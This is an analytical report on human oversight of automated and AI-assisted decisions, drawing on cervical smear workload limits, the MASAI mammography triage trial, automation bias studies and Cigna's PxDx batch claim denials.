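This also makes the fan-out formula easy to misuse. Neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, but the time between requests for help is much easier for a company to measure. Suppose a machine needs help every nine minutes on average but detects only half of these occasions. It then sends a request every 18 minutes on average, and with one-minute interactions the formula gives 19 machines per operator instead of ten. Using the time between requests therefore overstates how many machines one person can supervise, and the error grows as machines get worse at detecting their own problems.

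Waymo told Markey that software improvements have greatly reduced requests for help per mile. Requests would fall if the cars drove better, but also if they failed to recognise more of their difficulties. The crash record supports the first explanation. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Such a record is much harder to find for machines whose mistakes do not cause collisions, such as an AI agent that misreads a contract. To learn how many problems such an agent overlooks, someone has to check a random sample of the work it did without requesting help.

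## Cervical smear reading: a legal limit on slides per day

Federal law in the United States limits how many cervical smear slides a person may examine in a day, and laboratories must also recheck a sample of each reader's work. A smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the cervix. A technician called a cytotechnologist searches it for cells that are cancerous or might become so. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal, the laboratory reports the slide as negative, and in most cases nobody looks at it again. If the cytotechnologist missed abnormal cells, the patient may not find out until a later test or until she is ill.

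In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on women who were harmed because laboratories wrongly reported their smears as negative. Birdsong (2012) writes in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* that readers in some of these laboratories examined about 200 slides a day or more. The pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls in Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010) that some laboratories paid readers by the case.

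Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The regulations under this law, which Birdsong dates to 1993, allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Birdsong thinks some limit was clearly needed, but notes that there were no robust data on which to base the number.

### Personal limits, re-reading and referral

Like Medicare's limit of four operating rooms, the cap comes with duties. Each laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must set a personal limit of 100 slides a day or fewer for each reader, based on that reader's results, and reassess it at least every six months. ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), a statement from the cytotechnologists' society, quotes the regulation's warning that laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target.

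To judge a reader, the supervisor examines every slide on which the reader reported abnormal cells and compares the two opinions. The supervisor also uses a second reading of at least 10 percent of the slides the reader called negative, done by a qualified person such as a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist. A senior person can therefore correct the reader's false positives, but nobody else sees most of the cases the reader missed.

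The cap is also lower for a shorter working day, so a person who reads for four hours may examine only 50 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the rule by reading it in under four minutes. When a reader exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to re-read every slide from that day.

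The personal limits seem to have been largely a formality. Bredt estimated that 95 to 99 percent of readers had a personal limit of 100 slides a day, the maximum. He had never seen a laboratory catch a reader who exceeded the limit. He found the breaches himself with a calculator, and they completely surprised the laboratory. Moriarty still counts workload limits among the main reasons smear reading has improved since 1988. She may be right, but laboratories changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

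### How imaging machines doubled the limit

In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, a machine that scans a slide and picks out the 22 small fields of view where the cells look most suspicious. If the reader sees nothing abnormal in these fields, the slide is negative. Otherwise, the reader has to examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed a reader up to 200 slides a day with this machine. In 2008, it approved a similar machine, FocalPoint, which selects ten fields, and set the limit at 170 slides a day.

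Hardly anyone had read that many slides in a day. Elsheikh, a pathologist who led a professional task force on workload, explained the source of the numbers to a federal committee in 2012. The fastest of the eight readers in the ThinPrep trial examined about 120 slides a day in 4.2 hours of reading, and the trial's organisers scaled this up to 230 for an eight-hour day. None of the FocalPoint readers whose results the manufacturer reported worked more than five hours a day either.

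*Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes an eight-month study of four readers, two of whom found significantly fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon, when they were also reading faster. This casts doubt on scaling up to a full workday, which assumes that people read as well in the eighth hour as in the first.

Elsheikh also worked out how long a reader could look at each slide. At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Handling the slide takes 48 seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds to look at 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the reader would have 197 seconds to look at each slide. So doubling the number of slides reduces the looking time per slide by almost three quarters, because the other tasks take as long as before. The same would happen to someone who approves AI decisions and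 needs a fixed time to open each file and record a verdict.

Laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide when the reader examined both the fields the machine selected and the whole slide. In 2010, the FDA and the federal Medicare agency, which enforces the cap, agreed on a formula. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains it. A slide counts as half if the reader examines only the machine's fields, as one if they examine the whole slide without the machine, and as one and a half if they do both. The daily total may not exceed 100.

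A reader who never needs to look beyond the fields can still examine 200 slides. One who examines a fifth of them in full reaches the limit at 142, because the average slide then counts as 0.7. This is fair in that a full examination takes longer, but it also means that a laboratory can get more slides out of a reader who rarely examines one in full, and whether to do so depends on the reader's own doubts.

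### Two experiments with faster reading

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when the same people read faster. Three readers at a laboratory in Indianapolis, with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience, used the ThinPrep machine. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the final two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15 percent more. Colleagues re-read every slide.

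Levi and colleagues used the same study design with three other readers and the FocalPoint machine. Elsheikh presented the results to the committee. The last row of the table is the number of slides multiplied by the share that readers found abnormal.

| | ThinPrep, usual speed | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual speed | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per reader per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
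| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides found abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Abnormal slides found per day | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

The FocalPoint readers each examined 37 more slides a day, an increase of almost 50%, but found practically the same number of abnormal ones. At their usual rate, they would have found nearly 18 a day instead of 12. If the slides were comparable throughout, each reader misread about six more abnormal slides a day as negative.

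The ThinPrep result is less certain because the paper gives two conflicting counts of abnormal slides in the last phase. The figures for individual readers add up to 267 out of 3,107, or 8.6 percent, and a drop to that rate would still be unlikely by chance. The summary gives 300, which would be 9.7 percent of the same total, and a drop to that rate could easily be chance.

Re-reading found 11 missed cases in the first phase and 21 in the last, or 3.8 and 7.0 percent of the abnormal findings. The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues got a significant result by tripling both counts, reasoning that re-reading finds only about 30 percent of misses. There were probably more misses than re-reading found, but multiplying the counts adds no new evidence. Elsheikh (2015) later wrote that all these changes were significant in both studies, which is a stronger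 claim than the one in the original paper.

Most of the drop was in borderline cells, and the number of high-grade lesions, the ones most likely to become cancer, was 24 in both phases. Among the borderline cases that readers reported, the share with high-risk HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, rose from 48 to 59 percent. Elsheikh takes this as a sign that readers had raised their threshold and were under-reporting. That seems right, but the rise also suggests that they mostly stopped reporting the less dangerous cases. The counts work out to about 32 HPV-positive borderline cases per 1,000 slides in the first phase and 33 in the last.

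In interviews afterwards, the readers said they had stopped glancing outside the machine's fields and had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two used a timer to keep up their pace. They stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The researchers had told them that the target was not a quota, but they treated it as one. They felt guilty and did not think they could work like this routinely.

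The evidence covers only six readers over six to eight weeks. Speed always rose in the same order, so tiredness or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. The ThinPrep readers also knew that colleagues would re-read everything, which may have made them less careful. Still, it would be surprising if people could spend a quarter less time on each slide and skip steps they normally consider necessary without missing more.

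Elsheikh (2015) summarises a review of earlier studies, in which the ThinPrep machine helped readers find more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day but not at higher workloads. In most missed cases, the machine had shown abnormal cells to the reader, who did not recognise them. Laboratories could use the machine to find more disease or to read more slides, but beyond a certain speed it no longer helped them find more disease.

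### Seventy, eighty or a hundred

In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's readers who use these machines average no more than 70 slides each per day. The 2010 formula counts 100 actual slides as 70 if the reader examines 20 of them in full. The society also wanted readers to spend at most seven hours a day on smears and to fully examine at least 15 percent of slides, or twice the share that turns out abnormal if that is higher. This minimum makes it harder for readers to work faster by skipping full examinations.

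The federal maximum is still 100 slides a day. New York currently allows 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for a reader with a good record and the director's written approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a proposal from August, would raise the state limit to 100 for eight hours of actual reading and remove the exception. Laboratories would still have to reassess each reader every six months, and every three months during the first year with a semi-automated machine.

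A higher legal limit doesn't necessarily make people read faster. In a survey that Elsheikh showed the committee, readers at all hospital laboratories averaged 100 slides or fewer a day with imaging machines, and 88 percent of other laboratories stayed at or below 120. But few, if any, large commercial laboratories took part, and these have the strongest reason to use the full allowance. Moriarty mentioned rumours that, after the first machine came out, some employers told readers they could not go home until they had read 200 slides.

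### When AI chooses the cells

The newest systems show the reader a gallery of individual cells on a screen. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes one whose AI searches an image of 5,000 to 100,000 cells and displays 30 main pictures, with another 30 available. The reader must look at the whole gallery and can also move around the full image.

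Under the manufacturer's instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each case still counts as half a slide, so one person may read 200 cases a day. A case counts as one and a half slides if the reader also examines the whole glass slide under a microscope.

Hologic supports this with a study of 1,994 slides. Readers and pathologists using the AI caught 81.5 percent of high-grade lesions and cancers, compared with 74.0 percent with a microscope alone, but they also raised more false alarms. Among the twelve readers, typical time per case was almost unrelated to how many abnormal slides they caught. The fastest reader, with a median of 46 seconds, caught 92 percent, while the slowest, at 148 seconds, caught 98 percent but wrongly flagged 27 percent of the normal slides.

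This compares different people, some of whom may be fast because they are good, so it does not show that a reader can safely speed up. To learn what happens when a given reader has to go faster, researchers would need to repeat the experiment by Elsheikh and colleagues with the new system. Abnormal slides were also unusually common in Hologic's study, at 31 to 39 percent, compared with about 6 percent of a routine week's cases in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025). People tend to miss more when there is less to find, and Birdsong expects HPV vaccination to make abnormal slides even rarer.

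Murphy and colleagues had readers examine 1,500 cases with both the AI gallery and the older ThinPrep machine. Readers averaged 65 seconds per case with the gallery and 133 with ThinPrep. Of 87 cases that the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, the readers and pathologists flagged 74 with the gallery and 66 with ThinPrep, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same laboratory then switched to the AI system for its daily work. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 512,177 cases from before and after the switch. The average reader went from 74.5 to 94.7 cases a day. The share of abnormal results also rose, from 4.9 to 6.4 percent, which is the opposite of what happened in the workload experiments. One of the researchers works for Hologic, and nobody checked the additional findings against biopsies, so some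 may be false alarms. Murphy and colleagues had already found that the gallery led to more disagreement over slides originally reported as negative.

The results are compatible. In the workload experiments, people had less time for the same task, whereas the AI system shortened the task. A better tool can raise the number of cases a person can read well, but beyond some number they will still start to skip steps. Nobody seems to have measured that number for the AI gallery, and the limit of 200 doesn't establish it.

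### What re-reading one slide in ten can do

Re-reading 10 percent of negative slides gives an individual patient very little protection. If a reader misses her abnormal cells, there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone looks at the slide again. Elsheikh and colleagues cite a 30 percent detection rate for re-reading, so the chance that the missed cells are found this way is about 3 percent.

Re-reading is more useful as a check on the reader. Suppose a reader calls 9,000 slides negative in six months and 90 of them are actually abnormal. A random tenth of those slides contains nine of the misses on average, and re-reading finds about three. For a reader who misses twice as many, it finds about five. The supervisor can then lower that reader's daily limit or arrange training, which helps future patients.

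With such small numbers, luck matters a lot. In this example, the better reader would have at least as many recorded misses as the worse one in about one half-year out of five. Gill (2012) warned the federal committee that laboratories often don't know how to compare one reader's results with everyone else's, and may discipline people unfairly as a result.

Re-reading also takes up staff time. Under a standard that New York State Department of Health (2016) proposed, re-read slides count towards the re-reader's own daily limit. If ten people each read 100 slides by hand and about 93 percent are negative, they produce 93 re-readings a day, almost a full day's work for an eleventh person. The proposed standard also called for the re-read slides to include slides from patients at increased risk. This should find more missed cases, but a laboratory that re-reads more of these slides than chance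 would select has to allow for this when it estimates the original reader's overall error rate.

Lane describes a proposal to mix known abnormal slides into routine work, much like the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend for people who oversee AI agents. A laboratory can learn more from these slides than from a random re-reading, because every planted slide tests whether the reader catches an abnormality, while almost all the slides in a random re-reading really are negative. With 50 planted slides over six months, a reader who misses one in ten would miss about five, and one who misses one in five would miss about ten. The planted slides have to be indistinguishable from the rest and arrive at the normal pace, or the laboratory will measure how well people read when they know someone is watching.

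## Breast screening: AI decides how many radiologists read each scan

To catch missed cases, breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), whereas American smear laboratories re-read only about a tenth of their negative slides. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

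In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects something, colleagues discuss the images and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that, of the women screened in 2024, the Norwegian programme called back 3.2 percent and found cancer in 0.63 percent. Radiologists therefore read more than 99 percent of mammograms twice without finding cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so reserving the second reading for the women most likely to need it is appealing.

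### How the Swedish trial sorted the scans

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

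Radiologists in the AI group saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists first had to read the images without the marks. They were instructed to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1 percent, unless it was an obvious false alarm.

The trial used tiered review with an unusually cautious bottom tier. A radiologist still read every scan, and only the number of readings changed. The trial therefore cannot establish that it is safe to leave low-risk scans to AI alone.

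### More cancers from fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
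| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened than those in the comparison group. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the other group. False positives hardly differed between the groups.

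Tiering alone probably doesn't explain the extra cancers. Removing the second reader should, if anything, lower the number found, but these radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks to help them, and the trial cannot separate the effects. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found practically the same detection rate with AI as with ordinary double reading. Schemes that used AI to sort scans cut the initial readings by 44 to 70 percent, and MASAI was the only clear outlier among them in cancers found. Other programmes are therefore more likely to save readings than to find 29 percent more cancers.

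AI saves less time than the number of avoided readings suggests. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, the 48,444 readings saved in MASAI come to about 550 hours. Assessing a recalled woman takes a Norwegian radiologist about an hour, so the 83 additional recalls would take about 83 of those hours. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes only 9 percent of breast radiologists' working time in Norway. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the additional assessments would take more time than the programme saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI.

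### Cancers that surfaced between screenings

Reviewers look less closely at cases marked low-risk, so they may find few errors there even if the sorting is bad. This makes it hard to judge a sorting scheme by the errors they find. MASAI is good evidence for tiering because the researchers had another way to find missed cancers. A cancer that radiologists overlook may cause symptoms later, and Swedish registries record the diagnosis, so the researchers could follow all the women, including those with low scores.

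*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's rate could be at most 20 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the result narrowly met this condition.

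Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI reduces interval cancers by 12 percent. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). But it makes a large increase unlikely, which matters more for a scheme that removes almost half of the readings.

Sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, was also higher in the AI group, at 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. But sensitivity rises with every additional cancer found at screening, including any that would never have harmed the woman. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that would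 otherwise have been found later, in which case the next round of screening should find fewer. Reassuringly, both groups had just three cases of the low-grade early cancers most likely to be harmless.

Gommers and colleagues' abstract gives interval cancer rates only for each group as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the women with interval cancers had low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, allows a rough estimate. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. If the same proportion held in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers (55 percent) were in scans that only one radiologist read.

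A second reader would not have found most of these cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the three-dimensional mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed the cancer in 17 percent of cases. They saw no sign of it in 41 percent, and small or nonspecific signs in the rest.

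In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that score did not rise. A programme that tested the upgrade only on cancers its radiologists had found would measure a clear improvement without learning that the tool was no better at flagging the ones they miss. The same can happen with AI decisions if an organisation tests its risk scores only on errors that reviewers have caught.

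MASAI's results come from one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at a single Swedish unit. Fourteen of them had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. American radiologists interviewed for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) added that the study covered a single round of screening and that less experienced readers might get different results. Mammograms in the United States usually have only one reader, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Euronews reported on another major trial in November, in *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026).

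### One cancer in 5,000 scans

Lång and colleagues counted the cancers found at each risk level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column of the table uses the Norwegian average of 41 seconds for every reading, although high-risk scans probably take longer.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Readings per cancer found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | 58 hours |
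| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 2.4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 28 | 19 minutes |

Radiologists spent about two thirds of their readings on the scans with the lowest scores and found 2.5 percent of the cancers there. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that suggests sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist. On past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Removing the second reader from every scan would cut reading by only 50 percent, so under this scheme no radiologist would see most of the scans.

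Radiologists may have found only six cancers in the 30,464 low-risk scans because the group contained very few, or because they overlooked a larger share of them. As in the vigilance experiments, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, explain how this can happen even to an alert radiologist. A radiologist judges how likely cancer is from the image and from how common cancer is among such patients, then decides whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Radiologists found cancer in about 6 in 1,000 women screened in the AI group, and at that rate a woman with the shadow has an 11 percent chance of cancer. With the same shadow, the chance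 is 61 percent among women with a score of 10 and 0.4 percent among those with scores of 1 to 7.

A radiologist who recalls the second woman and clears the third may be using the information sensibly. Lång and colleagues relied on this when they designed the trial, expecting radiologists who knew the score to raise fewer false alarms in low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

The AI derived its score from the same image, so if it gave a low score because it overlooked the shadow, a radiologist who dismisses the shadow because of the score repeats the AI's mistake. Low scores therefore weaken the check on the scans that only one radiologist reads. That radiologist also gets almost no feedback. Someone who reads 5,000 low-risk scans a year will find about one cancer, so finding none in a year reveals very little about how carefully they looked.

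Nobody yet knows whether this happened in MASAI. Kristina Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the same AI on the comparison group's scans. This should show how many cancers two radiologists found, without seeing AI scores, in scans the AI rates as low-risk. If they found clearly more than single readers did in the AI group's low-risk scans, the low-risk label or the loss of the second reader would be a likely cause.

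A programme could also hide the score until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. This would keep that opinion independent, but the radiologist would lose a useful warning about high-risk scans. Hiding only the low scores would not work, because radiologists would soon learn that a missing score means a low one.

### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

A low score might be less likely to mislead an experienced radiologist. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. Every mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers told the radiologists that an AI system had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

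The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists put in the correct category. The last column combines the two results for a set of 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

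When the AI suggested the wrong category, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the right one. But even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, were wrong more than half of the time.

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a mostly reliable AI would therefore have trouble telling which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

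In this experiment, accepting every AI suggestion without review would have given the correct category for 70 percent of the 40 mammograms. The very experienced radiologists did about as well, and the two less experienced groups did worse. They corrected some wrong suggestions but also replaced many right ones with wrong answers.

Real AI systems may be wrong less than 30 percent of the time, and the radiologists might have been even less suspicious of a more reliable system. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read those 12 mammograms without one, and those mammograms may have been difficult. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

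Other experiments have had conflicting results on how much experience protects readers from AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers check brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of one set of cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent when an AI falsely reported an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms.

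Radiologists in MASAI rejected 61 percent of the AI's strongest warnings, even though their instructions were to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the system flagged 490 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. This is encouraging, but finding a cancer the AI has overlooked is in one respect harder than rejecting a false alarm, because a low score gives the radiologist a reason not to look closely.

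Dratsch told the radiologists' society RSNA that automation bias may be weaker if users feel accountable for their own decisions and if the system shows how probable each answer is. Both seem worth trying, but feeling accountable may not be enough, since telling students to verify the automated aid made no difference in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

### Twenty-five seconds per mammogram

Half of the readings in the Norwegian programme took 25 seconds or less. A standard examination has two images of each breast, so these readings took at most about six seconds per image on average. Such speed isn't necessarily careless, because most mammograms are normal and experienced readers can often recognise a normal one quickly.

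Radiologists sometimes miss things they are able to see. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate across all kinds of scans at 3 to 5 percent. In 60 to 80 percent of errors, the radiologist did not notice the abnormality. In the rest, they noticed it but misjudged or misreported what it meant. Knowing what a tumour looks like does not prevent the more common error if the radiologist passes over the spot where it is.

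These figures suggest that hurrying is risky, but unlike the smear-reading experiments in the dispute over daily slide limits, they don't measure the risk. MASAI didn't measure it either, because the researchers counted readings but didn't time them.

It is also hard to judge afterwards whether a radiologist should have seen something. Brady describes a study of earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. People who reviewed the mammograms without knowing the outcome saw evidence of cancer in 41 percent of them, while those who knew the outcome saw it in 75 percent. Anyone who holds a reviewer responsible for a missed error should therefore have a colleague examine the same case without being told what went wrong.

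### When the AI is switched off

AI can help experts find more while making them worse at finding things without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials of AI that points out possible growths. The AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

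A 2025 study compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, which may reflect a decline in the doctors' skill.

The study had no comparison group over the same period, so something else may explain the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection rates without AI were 20 percent in one trial and 40 percent in the other, so detection varies a lot with the patients and the clinic, and such differences could easily produce a six-point drop. Sánchez sees the result as a reason for further research and concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

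If the drop is real, it may be because doctors used to an AI that points things out search less actively when it is off, rather than because they have lost skill. They might recover quickly with some practice. For patients examined with AI, the gain in the trials was larger than this drop. The drop matters when the system fails or overlooks a growth, because the doctor then has to find it unaided.

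The doctors in this study had worked without AI before, unlike trainees who learn the job with it. Mitchell and colleagues' warning that AI erodes the skills needed for oversight therefore has some support from evidence on trained doctors, but that evidence is weak so far.

The MASAI trial may have avoided the problem by accident. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the comparison group, so they kept reading without AI about half of the time. A programme that uses AI for every scan would have to schedule sessions without it. The programme could then compare each radiologist's unaided results from year to year. Because there are only about six cancers per 1,000 women, it would need several thousand scans per radiologist to detect even a large decline.

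## Insurance denials and repeat prescriptions: doctors who sign for automated decisions

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist looked at every scan, but doctors can also sign off on a software decision without looking at the case. The American health insurer Cigna relied on this to refuse payment for tests and treatments. Utah is trying a more careful approach. Since January 2026, it has let an AI system renew prescriptions while doctors check the results, closely at first and then less and less.

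### Fifty denials in ten seconds

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the claim first. Normally a nurse screens the claim before a doctor, called a medical director, decides. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna saved money by simply paying for cheap tests.

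Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Its PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares each claim with the list and flags any mismatch for denial. Medical directors then signed the flagged denials electronically, in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Examining them at three minutes per file and six hours a day would have taken that doctor about 1,000 working days.

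In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on not examining the claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. It is unclear how many claims the system approved, so the 300,000 denials aren't enough to work out how often it was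 wrong.

### What the signature proved

The medical directors had the qualifications and authority to judge these claims, but they lacked the "epistemic access" that Sterz and colleagues list among the conditions for oversight. They did not see the patient's records, and former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. A signature from a doctor in this position shows who approved the denial, but not that anyone examined the claim. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them little reason to slow down.

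In effect, Cigna made the medical decision when it wrote the list. A doctor who spends a day working out whether a test ever makes sense for a given diagnosis can settle thousands of claims at once, perhaps more consistently than colleagues who judge them one by one. But a list works badly for unusual patients, who are the main reason to have a doctor look at individual claims. Having doctors sign every denial added very little. If Cigna wanted to rely on the list, it could have had them check the list thoroughly and examine a sample of the denials instead.

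### The lawsuits and the new rules

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to examine claims individually as state law requires. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients cannot tell from a signed letter whether a doctor studied their file or clicked through a batch.

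The court has not yet decided whether PxDx was lawful. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a timetable that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

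Lawmakers and regulators have tightened the rules. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, also require insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

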